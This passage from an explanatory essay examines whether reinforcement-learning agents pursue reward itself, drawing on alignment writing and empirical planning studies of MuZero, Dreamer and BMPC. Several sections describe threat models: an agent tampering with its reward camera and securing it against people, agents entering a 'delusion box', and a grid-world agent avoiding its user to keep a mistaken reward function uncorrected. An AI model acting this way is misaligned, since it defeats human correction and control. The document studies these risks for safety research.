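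The second network is recurrent, so it carries information from one pull to the next. It also receives its past rewards as input. REINFORCE trains it in the same way, over many swaps, and then training stops for good. After the next swap, the network pulls the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then abruptly changes to the other one. Its weights have not changed, but they contain a procedure for using the record of recent failures in its memory.

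A calculation shows why it might take about five failures. Suppose the good lever pays 70% of the time and the bad one 30%, and the network's experience justifies 98% confidence that left is the good one. The odds are then 49 to 1. A failure has a 30% chance on the good lever and a 70% chance on the bad one, so each failure multiplies the odds by 3/7. Leaving aside the small chance of another swap in the meantime, the odds run

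$$49 \;\to\; 21 \;\to\; 9 \;\to\; 3.9 \;\to\; 1.7 \;\to\; 0.7$$

After the fifth failure in a row, right is the better choice. Training favours networks that behave as if they did this calculation, because they get more reward, even though REINFORCE contains no model of the machine or representation of a swap.

On Turner's account, a policy trained by REINFORCE can improve without representing reward, but the example shows that some such policies do learn to track it. If past rewards are among the inputs and the rewarded actions keep changing, then tracking reward is the best policy, and training can find it. Dreamer's policy also takes a running memory as input, so it might learn something similar wherever its observations reveal past rewards.

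The second network's goal, if it has one, is less clear. Branwen describes the network as having learned a model-based algorithm that aims at reward. But he also notes that it could be replaced by a single line of code that stays with the current lever while recent rewards are high enough and otherwise switches. That rule responds to reward without predicting or planning anything. Also, because the only task is to collect reward, the example doesn't separate reward from the task and so can't show whether the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense.

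Branwen doesn't sharply distinguish between the two kinds of training. A model-free method can produce an agent that optimizes reward, and planning can lead to a habit that takes little computation and doesn't optimize reward. He thinks the outcome depends on the environment, the data and the amount of computation.

### Herd's argument about smarter planners

Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher who previously studied decision-making in the brain, expects the third view to become more accurate as agents improve. He accepts Turner's account for simple model-free systems, which act from habit. A planning agent chooses the actions with the highest estimated future reward. If its estimates improve, its choices will bring it closer to the real maximum. Herd concludes that reward is the optimization target of any sufficiently smart agent of this kind, unless its designers take great care to prevent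 it.

People seem to be a counterexample, since some sacrifice their lives for others, and many say they would refuse to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give them a simulated life of perfect experiences. Herd answers that people do optimize reward, but badly. They imagine a few striking outcomes and roughly average how rewarding each one seems. Someone considering the machine pictures the grief of the family they would leave behind, and this outweighs the pleasures they don't imagine in detail. He thinks a more rational person would pursue reward more strictly.

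Other participants objected that some very capable and rational people give up reward when it conflicts with what they hold most dear. Even if clever people were slightly more inclined to seek pleasure, that weak correlation would not make pleasure their target. One objector added that a consistent pleasure-seeker has to plan for the long term and resist immediate pleasures, and that anyone who can do this can use the same ability to pursue another aim. People often take up a project because it satisfies a need, and still care about it when it no longer does.

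Byrnes's account of desires explains the refusals as well as Herd's does. On Byrnes's account, people judge the machine by what they care about now, which includes their family. The two accounts differ over someone who fully understands that they would feel no grief inside the machine. Herd's argument implies that this person should be more willing to enter, while Byrnes's gives no reason to expect that. Thoughtful people who still refuse are therefore some evidence against Herd. He can reply that their imagination is still biased towards striking outcomes, but this is hard to test without an independent measure of how well people predict reward.

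For artificial agents, much depends on whether the planner or the reward predictor improves. In the corridor, a planner that searches further with the same faulty predictor still walks to the empty end, and the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues shows that perfect planning on a slightly biased reward estimate can earn the worst possible reward. Herd's conclusion holds only if the predictor becomes accurate, including in situations the agent has never visited, and he does make accurate estimates a condition of his claim. An agent that met this condition would collect a great deal of reward, whether the planning rule or the predictor counts as its goal.

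## The view that reward is evidence about value

On the fourth view, a reward signal is evidence about how valuable something is, and the agent pursues the value rather than the signal. Paul de Font-Reaulx defends this view in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), mainly for people and animals. Applied to artificial agents, it implies that a reward predictor is useful only to the extent that the rewards it learned from were good evidence of value.

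In standard reinforcement learning, reward both trains the agent and is what the agent tries to get. De Font-Reaulx argues that nothing in people plays both roles. Innate signals from food, sex and injury could train people. But if those signals were also what people try to get, love and science would matter only as means to them, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produced them. Acquired goals, such as proving a theorem or raising happy children, are more plausible as what people try to get. But people seem to acquire such goals by learning, and that learning would require them to already be trying to get something.

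According to evidentialism, innate signals train the reward predictor, but its target is a hidden quantity that de Font-Reaulx calls basic value. The analogy is with depth perception, in which light from an object produces a signal in the retina and the brain uses that signal to represent how far away the object is. The representation is about the distance, not the retina. An optical illusion can distort it, but someone who knows how the illusion works can discount what they see. Similarly, a person could discount a reward that they knew came from an electrode.

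This doesn't require basic value to exist outside the mind. De Font-Reaulx imagines a man called Kurt who tries to maximise holiness. Holiness explains what Kurt does even if nothing in the world is holy.

### The hidden parameter

In the formal version, a hidden parameter $\theta$ fixes the basic value $u_\theta(s,a,s')$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$. The agent never observes $\theta$. After each step it receives an observation $o$, such as a reward signal, whose probability depends on $\theta$. It then updates its belief $b(\theta)$ by Bayes' rule:

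$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \;\propto\; P(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta)\; b_t(\theta)$$

The agent rates an option by averaging the option's value over all hypotheses about $\theta$, weighted by their probability. Standard reinforcement learning is the special case in which the reward signal is the value.

Suppose an agent thinks a new food is equally likely to have a basic value of 1 or 0. Valuable food produces a pleasant signal 80% of the time, and worthless food 30% of the time. After one pleasant signal, the probability that the food is valuable is $0.8/(0.8+0.3)$, or 73%. After a second, it is 88%. If the agent then learns that an electrode produced the second signal, and would have done so regardless of the food's value, the probability returns to 73%. The agent also gains nothing by switching on the electrode, since it knows in advance that the signal will carry no information. De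 Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent of this kind would not wirehead, that is, pursue the reward signal instead of what the signal is supposed to indicate.

An agent can also learn basic value without Bayes' rule. Temporal-difference learning, a standard way to train a value function, moves each estimate towards the latest signal plus the estimated value of the next state:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,o_{t+1} + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

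If the agent keeps its values in a table, these estimates still converge on the correct ones provided that the signal is right on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,o_{t+1} \mid s,a,s'\,] = u_{\theta^*}(s,a,s')$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true parameter. Individual signals can be wrong as long as the errors cancel out. If basic value is healthy eating and the signal responds to sugar, the errors don't cancel and the agent learns to overrate sweets. A reward predictor trained by regression needs the same condition, because it learns the average signal.

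The convergence result does not protect such an agent from wireheading, though. The agent that discounted the electrode had a model of how its signals arise. A temporal-difference learner has no such model, so it will learn a high value from an electrode that always delivers a high signal. The same is true of the reward predictors in Dreamer and PlaNet.

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) designed an earlier agent that uses reward to learn a utility function. To prevent wireheading, they combined this use of reward with a constraint on the agent's actions, defined in terms of the agent's own beliefs.

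### Values inside a model of reward

John Wentworth and David Lorell, two AI alignment researchers, reached a similar view by asking how people find out what they value. *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024) distinguishes between learning and learning about something. A system learns if its behaviour adapts to its environment, but it learns about something only if it represents that thing and revises the representation to make it more accurate. People seem to learn about their own values, which is puzzling because evidence shows what is the case, whereas values concern what ought to be. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the brain treats reward signals as evidence about its values. The follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, compares values to a fictional character whom people can see only on a screen or a page, with reward signals as the screen.

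In Wentworth's version, the mind models its reward function and improves that model as rewards arrive. Values are a hidden variable in the model, alongside other things that explain rewards. For example, the model can include the fact that heroin produces reward without being valuable. Someone could then correctly predict that heroin would be very rewarding and still not want it.

Byrnes objected that some part of the mind must be wired to decisions, so that the agent does whatever that part scores highly. If this part is a variable in a learned model, something has to mark it as the one to act on. Byrnes asked how the mark would end up on the right variable, and what would happen if the model had no suitable one. He puts the value function outside the world model. An adult's world model may include a representation of their value function, but the representation is separate from the function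 itself, just as a mental picture of an arm is separate from the arm.

Wentworth accepted part of the objection. People sometimes do things they know at the time go against their values, so he tentatively concluded that even their estimated values do not directly control their decisions. He guessed that the structure of the part of the model concerned with values is largely built in, but he didn't know the details.

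In an artificial planner, the wiring is known. PlaNet's search uses the reward predictor's output because engineers connected the two. But this output forecasts the whole reward, whatever produces it. To build Wentworth's proposal, they would have to split the forecast into a part due to value and a part due to distortion,

$$\hat r = \hat v + \hat d$$

and let the planner use only $\hat v$. Regression compares only the sum with the reward received. If a drug gives a reward of 10, a split of 10 and 0 fits as well as a split of 0 and 10, so the rewards alone can't teach the network which part is value.

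### The signal or its cause

A similar ambiguity can arise in ordinary training. Suppose a sensor in the corridor sends the agent a reward of 1 whenever it registers a coin. During training, the sensor registers a coin exactly when the agent is at the coin. The reward predictor has one input for the coin and one for the sensor's reading, and for simplicity it has no input for the end of the corridor. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data. Gradient descent starting with both weights at zero gives each input a weight of 0.5.

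If the agent held a picture of a coin in front of the sensor, a predictor that had learned the cause of the reward would forecast 0, and one that had learned the signal would forecast 1. The trained predictor forecasts 0.5.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would settle this question by experiment, with dangerous results. Cohen and Hutter give a short version in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (2022). In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. Past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. To find out which of the two determines its reward, the agent could put a piece of paper with a different number between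 the box and the camera. Its reward would match the paper, refuting the hypothesis that reward depends on the box's number. The agent would then try to control what the camera sees and secure the camera against interference, including from people.

Cohen explains the assumptions in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The agent must form hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do, and it must plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes recognising when information is worth having. It must not start out overwhelmingly confident that the box is what matters, and it must lose little by testing its hypotheses. Cohen also assumes that some available course of action would let the agent take control, and that a more capable agent would beat people who tried to stop it.

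Whether the agent tests the camera hypothesis depends heavily on the probability it starts with. If the agent cares only about its next five rewards, each between 0 and 1, and gives the hypothesis a probability of one in a billion, testing it can add at most five billionths to its expected reward. Almost any loss of expected reward from running the test would outweigh that gain. Cohen thinks a chess program is safe for this reason, since "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that evaluates chess games and could be tampered with.

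One interviewer suggested training the agent on examples in which paper covers the box and someone marks the reward as false. Cohen replied that a slightly longer hypothesis would still fit: reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button that marks it as false. Such examples might make the camera hypothesis complicated enough for the agent to ignore, but he does not know whether this would work.

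Cohen also answers Turner's claim that reward is not the optimization target. An agent that plays a series of new video games has to learn from its observations what counts as success in each. Some observation, such as the score, must therefore serve as evidence about its goal. Cohen calls this observation reward, and the agent may be able to interfere with it. He and de Font-Reaulx both treat reward as evidence about what to pursue, but they reach opposite conclusions about wireheading.

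Cohen's agent and the evidentialist agent differ because they make different assumptions about the evidence. Suppose each is 80% confident that coins are what matters and 20% confident that the sensor's reading is. Each holds a picture of a coin up to the sensor and receives a reward of 1. Cohen's agent assumes that the reward it receives is the quantity it is maximising. The coin hypothesis predicted 0, so the agent rejects it. The evidentialist agent knows that pictures fool sensors, so both of its hypotheses predicted a signal of 1 and its confidence doesn't change. It values a real coin at 1, since a coin satisfies both hypotheses, and the picture at 0.2, since the picture satisfies only the sensor hypothesis. With a discount of 0.9 per move, it would use the picture only if the coin were at least 16 moves further away.

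*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) identifies a drawback of this protection in what it calls direct learning. A direct-learning agent tries to maximise a hidden reward function and treats its user's actions as evidence about that function, much as in evidentialism. Since the agent never observes the true rewards, it cannot learn from data how reliable its evidence is, so its designers have to specify this. If they get it wrong, the agent may ignore a genuine correction. It might also seek information by unacceptable means, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

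A plain regression network doesn't meet Cohen's first two assumptions. It has one set of weights rather than several competing hypotheses, and a planner like PlaNet assigns no value to testing its predictions. Such an agent would not deliberately set up the experiment with the picture, but it might hold up the picture by accident. Training would then treat the reward of 1 as the correct answer. To fit this case along with the old ones, the network needs a weight of 1 on the sensor and 0 on the coin, so it would end up predicting reward from the signal alone, as Cohen's agent does.

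### Judging future plans by the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that have no reason to seek a change in their reward function, even though they don't treat reward as evidence. A standard agent at step $k$ tries to maximise the rewards it will receive, which depend on the reward function in force at each later step $t$. A "current-reward-function" agent uses its present function to judge every future state:

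$$\text{standard: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current-function: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

$S_t$ is the state and $\Theta_t$ is the reward function at step $t$. Rewriting the function to give higher rewards can increase the first sum but doesn't by itself increase the second.

They illustrate this with a grid world in which the agent is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area. By mistake, the initial reward function gives 1 for each rock in the area and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch these numbers between 1 and −1. The best behaviour for each type of agent is different:

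| Agent | Best behaviour by its own standard |
|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both numbers to 1, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current-function, takes later changes into account | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Current-function, plans as if no change will come | Leaves the tiles alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
| Direct learning, trusts the user | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

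The second agent protects a mistaken reward function because it foresees that a corrected one would make it stop collecting rocks. The third agent plans as though its current function will guide all its later actions, so it has no reason to resist correction.

The guarantee for the third agent needs two assumptions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, an agent that could win people's trust by showing them a more cooperative reward function would have a reason to change its own. The function must also score states of the world, not the reward function in force at the time. The second agent needs the further assumption that its reward function carries no information about what will happen next. Without that assumption, the agent might alter the function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

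PlaNet resembles the third agent, because its imagined futures leave its own networks unchanged. But it scores those futures with a learned predictor. If its current predictor puts a weight of 0.5 or 1 on the sensor's reading, it already assigns some reward to holding up the picture. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it applies to changes in the scoring function, and a picture in front of the sensor changes only the function's input.

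### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), study an extreme form of input tampering, a "delusion box" that gives an agent direct control over everything it observes, including its reward. They compare agents that seek reward, a goal, accurate predictions or knowledge. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves fully as expected, presumably because it learns nothing from observations it has chosen itself. The reward-seeking agent uses the box, and its only remaining task is then to survive.

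Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that an agent can avoid the box if its utility function scores the modeled state of the world rather than the agent's observations. Much as Byrnes avoids cigarettes, Hibbard avoids methamphetamine, because his model of the world predicts that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his wife.

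Hibbard's solution requires an accurate model, but he points out that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

Everitt and colleagues add that the utility function must match the way the agent's model encodes beliefs. One version of a model might represent 90% confidence that a task is done as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version as (0.1, 0.9). If a utility function designed for the first version were used with the second, it would assign high utility when the agent believes the task is not done. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it has done the task, or nothing will cause its beliefs to track this.

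The reward predictors in PlaNet and Dreamer partly fit Hibbard's design. They score an internal state that summarises what the agent has observed, which works somewhat like a set of beliefs. But the designers of Hibbard's agents chose the utility function, while these predictors learn what to score highly from the rewards the agent receives. If Dreamer entered a delusion box by accident and received a high reward, its predictor would learn to give a high score to being there. A more accurate world model wouldn't prevent this, and might help the predictor recognise the box.

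### Where the credit for a reward goes

An agent can know about its reward signal without coming to want it. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes discusses three factors that affect whether the agent credits an unexpected reward to the signal itself, and so comes to want the signal more.

He calls the first "finders keepers". A child learns that eating candy is rewarding, and years later learns that certain brain signals accompany the same reward. By then the idea of candy already predicts the reward accurately, so the brain signals get no credit. Psychologists call this effect blocking.

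A regression-trained predictor can show the same effect. Suppose the corridor agent's predictor reaches a weight of 1 on the coin before the agent can read the sensor. When the sensor's reading becomes visible, the prediction at the coin is already correct, so the error is 0 and the sensor's weight stays at 0. The agent therefore has no reason to hold up a picture. If both inputs had been visible from the start, each would have had a weight of 0.5.

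This protection can wear off. Many training methods penalise large weights, and they penalise two weights of 0.5 less than weights of 1 and 0. If the agent discards its early experience and keeps training, such a penalty will gradually move credit to the sensor. An accidental success with the picture would move credit faster because it would produce a large error.

Timing is the second factor. If credit goes mainly to whatever came just before an unexpected reward, the reward signal itself arrives too late to get much of it. In artificial agents, engineers decide which state to pair with each reward. Dreamer predicts each reward from an internal state that already includes the observation from the same step. Many Atari games show the score on the screen, so timing would not stop Dreamer's predictor from relying on the score.

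Byrnes's third factor is a possible bias towards features that are simple functions of sensory input, over abstract ideas. In people, this bias would favour the taste of candy over the idea of a brain signal. In an agent whose camera input includes a number equal to its reward, it would favour the reward signal.

Byrnes expects that agents will usually have a weak desire for reward, which competes with other desires, rather than a strong one that overrides them. An agent avoids the strong kind if credit has gone to something other than reward at least once, but the weak kind is much harder to avoid. The predictor with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would give an agent the weak kind. It scores the picture half as high as a real coin, so a planner using it would choose the picture when the coin was far enough away.

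Writers also disagree about whether second-hand information can change what an agent wants. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less. On the evidentialist view, the inference from the calorie count directly revises the person's estimate of the donut's value. Byrnes, who treats learning facts and learning desires as separate processes, notes that people become addicted to cocaine by using it, not by reading about it. A reward predictor trained by regression is closer to Byrnes's example, because it learns only from rewards the agent has received. Reading the calorie count could still affect a planner's choice if its dynamics model then predicted a consequence, such as weight gain, to which the reward predictor already gave a low score.

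## How much of the agent's behaviour depends on the predictor

The four views can often describe the same behaviour in different words, but they imply different effects of changing an agent's reward predictor. If the predictor is the agent's goal, the agent's actions should depend heavily on it, whereas if it is only a teacher, a trained agent should act much the same without it. Many agents that search before they act also have a policy that can act alone, so researchers can switch off the search and measure how much worse the agent does. If it does almost as well, a predictor that only the search uses can hardly be its goal. Turner reasoned this way when he pointed out how well AlphaZero plays without search.

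### Two things to measure

The gain from search is the difference in average score between the agent with search and its policy alone:

$$G = J_{\text{search}} - J_{\text{policy}}$$

A second quantity measures dependence on the reward predictor directly. It is the share of situations in which replacing the predictor $\hat r$ with a different one, $\hat r'$, changes the action that the agent chooses:

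$$D = \Pr_{s \sim d}\big[\,a(s;\hat r) \neq a(s;\hat r')\,\big]$$

Here $d$ describes which situations the test covers. Most experiments report $G$, which is easier to measure, but the argument about goals depends on $D$.

The gain from search can be zero even when $D$ is 1. Suppose the corridor agent has a policy that always goes right and a planner that searches to both ends using the original faulty predictor. In the training corridors, policy and planner both reach the coin, so the gain from search is zero. If someone moves the coin to cell 3 and starts the agent anywhere from cell 4 to cell 9, both go right and earn nothing, so the gain is still zero. But installing the correct predictor would make the planner turn left in all six cells, so $D$ is 1 in these new situations, compared with 0 in the training corridors.

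Search can also raise an agent's score without help from the reward predictor, for example by combining a good dynamics model with a good value function.

### MuZero with and without search

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) is the main study of how much search improves performance. MuZero uses search to compute the targets that its policy learns to match, to choose moves during training, and to choose moves at test time. Hamrick and colleagues trained versions that used search for only some of these purposes, and scored each version on a scale where 0 is an untrained agent and 100 is the full MuZero.

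The simplest version looked only one step ahead when computing targets and always acted from its policy. Its median score across eight tasks was 46.7. The other versions also acted from the policy alone at test time, but made more use of search in training:

| Task | Search for targets only | Search for training moves only | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum) | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
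| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah (running) | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Hero (an Atari game) | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

Search in training therefore raised the median by about 44 points, and search at test time added only about 10 more. The exceptions were Acrobot, where the agent lost two thirds of its score without test-time search, and Go, where its wins against a strong amateur-level program fell from 72% to 40%. Hamrick and colleagues did not train a version that searched only at test time, so the study does not show how much search could improve a policy trained without it.

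After training, the agents were tested with different amounts of search. On the seven tasks other than Go, they scored 7.4 points higher with the usual amount of search than with none. Raising the budget from the usual level to 625 simulations per move lowered the median score by 4.7 points, possibly because errors build up in long imagined sequences.

In another test, they replaced the learned model with the game's own simulator, so that the search used real next states and real rewards. This resembles installing a correct reward predictor, except that it also corrects the dynamics. For most budgets, the median gain was only about 2 points. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but there the simulator also provided hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. The effect elsewhere may have been small because the learned predictions were already accurate in these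 familiar games, or because the policy and value function largely determined the choices.

Another result suggests that the policy and value function matter a great deal. Hamrick and colleagues tried a breadth-first search, which tries every move in turn without using the policy. Scores collapsed, even with the simulator. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each of the five moves once and pick the best, but this did much worse than the policy alone. They attribute the failure to the value function, which tends to be wrong about moves that the policy rarely makes. Real rewards could not make up for this, because searching one move ahead in Sokoban turns up few of them.

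### Search in unfamiliar mazes

These scores mostly come from situations like those in training, where a policy has had ample opportunity to learn which actions search would select. If the predictor serves as the agent's goal, behaviour should depend on the predictor more in new situations, where the policy has not learned what to do.

Hamrick and colleagues tested this by training Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then moving them to new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Search with the simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but the scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the new kind of maze. They conclude that planning can make up for small changes if the model is good enough, but cannot produce strong generalization by itself.

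This counts against the idea that MuZero falls back on a well-founded plan for reward when its habits fail. It is weaker evidence about whether the predictor affects what the agent does, because a search that often changed the agent's moves, sometimes for better and sometimes for worse, would also produce little gain in score.

### AlphaGo Zero

Search made a far larger difference to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind developed before AlphaZero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) reports its ratings on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, or odds of 3 to 1. With search and five seconds per move, the program scored 5,185. Without search, it played the move to which its network assigned the highest probability, and scored 3,055. Taken at face value, the gap of 2,130 points means odds of over 100,000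 to 1 in favour of the version with search.

By comparison, the improvement from 40% to 72% in Hamrick and colleagues' small-board Go equals about 230 Elo points, if results against one opponent carry over to others. The gain from search can therefore vary greatly even between two versions of the same game.

Both sides of the argument over AlphaZero's target could cite the AlphaGo Zero figures. The network alone was nearly as strong as the earlier program that beat the European champion Fan Hui, which had an Elo rating of 3,144, but the full program was far stronger than either. The contributions of network and search are also hard to separate, because the network learned by matching the moves that search had chosen in earlier games, and the search relied on the network.

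AlphaGo Zero has no reward predictor. Its network is a value function, which estimates who will win. AlphaGo Zero's large gain from search therefore shows how much looking ahead can matter, but not that an agent depends on predicted rewards.

### Policies that imitate a planner

The gain from search also depends on how the policy learns. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) compared two closely related agents with and without their planners. TD-MPC2 trains its policy to choose actions that the value function rates highly. BMPC builds on TD-MPC2 but trains its policy to imitate the planner. The comparison used eight tasks from each of three collections: DeepMind Control (various simulated bodies), HumanoidBench (a simulated humanoid robot) and Meta-World (a simulated robot arm).

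| Agent and tasks | With its planner | Policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, DeepMind Control | 657 | 367 |
| BMPC, DeepMind Control | 711 | 706 |
| TD-MPC2, HumanoidBench | 761 | 224 |
| BMPC, HumanoidBench | 769 | 428 |
| TD-MPC2, Meta-World | 67% | 38% |
| BMPC, Meta-World | 58% | 83% |

The clearest case is a task in which a simulated humanoid has to walk. TD-MPC2 scored 899 with its planner and 142 without it, while BMPC scored 917 with its planner and 930 without it. Both planners look three steps ahead and score plans with a reward predictor and a value function. BMPC walks well without its planner because its policy has learned to do what the planner would do. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a similar process in agents that train a policy on simulated experience. It describes optimization as "amortized into the policy parameters", which means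 that training does in advance the work a planner would otherwise repeat at every step.

Training the policy to imitate the planner did not remove the gain from planning on every benchmark. On HumanoidBench, BMPC averages 289 with its planner and 187 with the policy alone, even after excluding a single reaching task that dominates the averages. On Meta-World, the policy did better alone, though with three training runs per task this difference could easily be noise.

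This comparison creates a problem for the argument from small gains. If a small gain meant that the predictor was not the goal, the predictor would be TD-MPC2's goal in the walking task but not BMPC's, even though it has the same function in both planners. A defender of the argument could reply that an agent's goal depends on the whole agent, and that BMPC's policy now contains whatever its planner used to contribute. But BMPC normally acts on its planner's choice, so a different reward predictor might still change its actions immediately.

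Dream-MPC is a new planner that Spieler and Behnke added to these agents. It takes five action sequences from the policy and adjusts each one by gradient ascent, which moves the actions in the direction that most increases the predicted return minus a penalty for uncertainty. The reward predictor therefore helps determine both how the actions change and which sequence the planner chooses. With BMPC, Dream-MPC raised the averages to 725 on DeepMind Control and 874 on HumanoidBench. It evaluates the world model 15 times per step, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2's standard planner.

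Spieler and Behnke also added a version of the planner to the original Dreamer, which normally acts without using its reward predictor. The average score on four control tasks with image input rose from about 410 to 478. Some of the gain may have come from better training data, because the planner was also active during training. Still, adding the planner changes the reward predictor's role, because the planner uses it before every action. An engineer could add the planner without altering the predictor's weights.

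### Whether search can correct a misled policy

Suppose a policy has learned to run to the right end of the corridor and the coin is now on the left. Search could save the agent if its imagined trips to the coin came with accurate predicted rewards. He and colleagues, who found that MuZero's model is less accurate for behaviour unlike its own, also looked at how these errors grow. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole, which involves balancing a pole, and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, saving each agent at several points in training. For a given sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the real rewards with the predicted ones:

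$$\left|\;\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\;\right|$$

The model's error was close to zero for short sequences and grew with length, even for the agent's own behaviour. The error was larger on sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose, and this difference seemed to become clearer with more training. When He and colleagues used a model from one point in training to evaluate the agent's behaviour at another, the model was most accurate on behaviour from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. If a model does not rate a better policy higher, the agent will not find that policy by searching longer.

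To test planning directly, they then removed the value function and estimated each position's value by playing out random moves inside the model, so the search relied on predicted rewards and states. They ran the search both with the policy guiding it as usual and with all moves starting out equally likely. Without the policy's guidance, search worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With guidance, it beat the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than search with a perfect model did, and it never beat the policy in Breakout.

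A misled policy is therefore hard to correct, because it steers the search away from the neglected option and has collected little data there, which makes predictions about that option unreliable. Removing the policy's guidance stops it from steering the search away, but the search must then rely on those unreliable predictions.

MuZero's ordinary search, with its value function, clearly outperformed the policy throughout training in all three games. This seems to conflict with the small gains that Hamrick and colleagues found. He and colleagues suggest that the earlier policies may already have been close to optimal, so search had little to improve. That would fit the BMPC results.

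Planning compensates for some errors. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) studied two board games and three Atari games and found that MuZero's imagined states became less accurate the further it looked ahead. MuZero still played well because planning corrected for the inaccuracies, although very large searches could make it play worse. Averaging over many imagined futures probably helps when their errors differ, but it would not help with the corridor predictor, which overrates the right end in every imagined future that reaches it.

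*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives a mathematical example of how such errors can survive training. It uses a simplified version of MuZero's loss, which measures how well a model predicts the rewards for a sequence of actions but not how well it predicts the states. Suppose an episode lasts 20 moves and only the last affects the reward, with left giving a reward of 1 and right giving 0. A faulty model predicts these rewards correctly, except that it predicts a reward of 100 for going right 20 times in a row. An agent that moves at random tries this sequence about once in a million episodes, so 10,000 recorded episodes would have only a 1% chance of revealing the error. A planner that used the model would choose this sequence and receive a reward of 0.

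The false reward in this example comes from the dynamics. The model predicts that going right repeatedly leads to a special state, which doesn't exist, and the reward rule assigns 100 to that state. A reward forecast can therefore be wrong even when the reward predictor is correct. The measure used by He and colleagues doesn't separate these cases, because it combines errors about reward with errors about where actions lead.

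Jiang also shows that with random outcomes, unlimited data may not help. Suppose an agent moves at random, and its last move gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, depending on which of two states it has landed in. A correct model that samples one of these states will predict the wrong reward half the time, for an average squared error of 0.5. A false model with a single state that always gives 0.5 has an error of 0.25, so minimising the loss favours it. But the false model leaves out the fact that an agent could get 1 every time by looking at its state before moving.

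### Changing the reward and watching the behaviour

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to measuring $D$. Its test starts with two goals, one with a reward of 4 and the other with a reward of 2, so an agent learns to go to the 4-reward goal from almost everywhere. Then that goal's reward drops to 1, and the agent trains only while confined to a small area around it. An agent that plans with an up-to-date reward predictor should now head for the other goal whenever it starts outside this area. The test adapts one that neuroscientists use to detect planning in rodents and people, as *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) explains.

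PlaNet and DreamerV2 both adapted poorly when the experiment changed the environment's reward, and earlier work had found the same for MuZero. An agent's predictor has to learn such a change before the change can affect the agent's behaviour, so poor adaptation doesn't show that behaviour barely depends on predicted reward.

Wan and colleagues separated these steps in simple agents that stored their estimates in tables. Two of the agents learned the same kind of reward predictor and dynamics model. One updated its value estimates for randomly chosen states and adapted. The other updated only the value of the state it was in, so its values outside the small area remained out of date. It mostly wandered back and forth between the goals and collected nothing. Learning the new reward was not enough to correct its behaviour, because its choices also depended on old values. Wan and colleagues think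 this partly explains MuZero's failure.

PlaNet has no value function, so its failure needs another explanation. Its networks may have been unable to learn the local change without disturbing their predictions elsewhere. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) supports this explanation by showing that PlaNet and Dreamer agents can adapt when they use different models for different parts of the environment.

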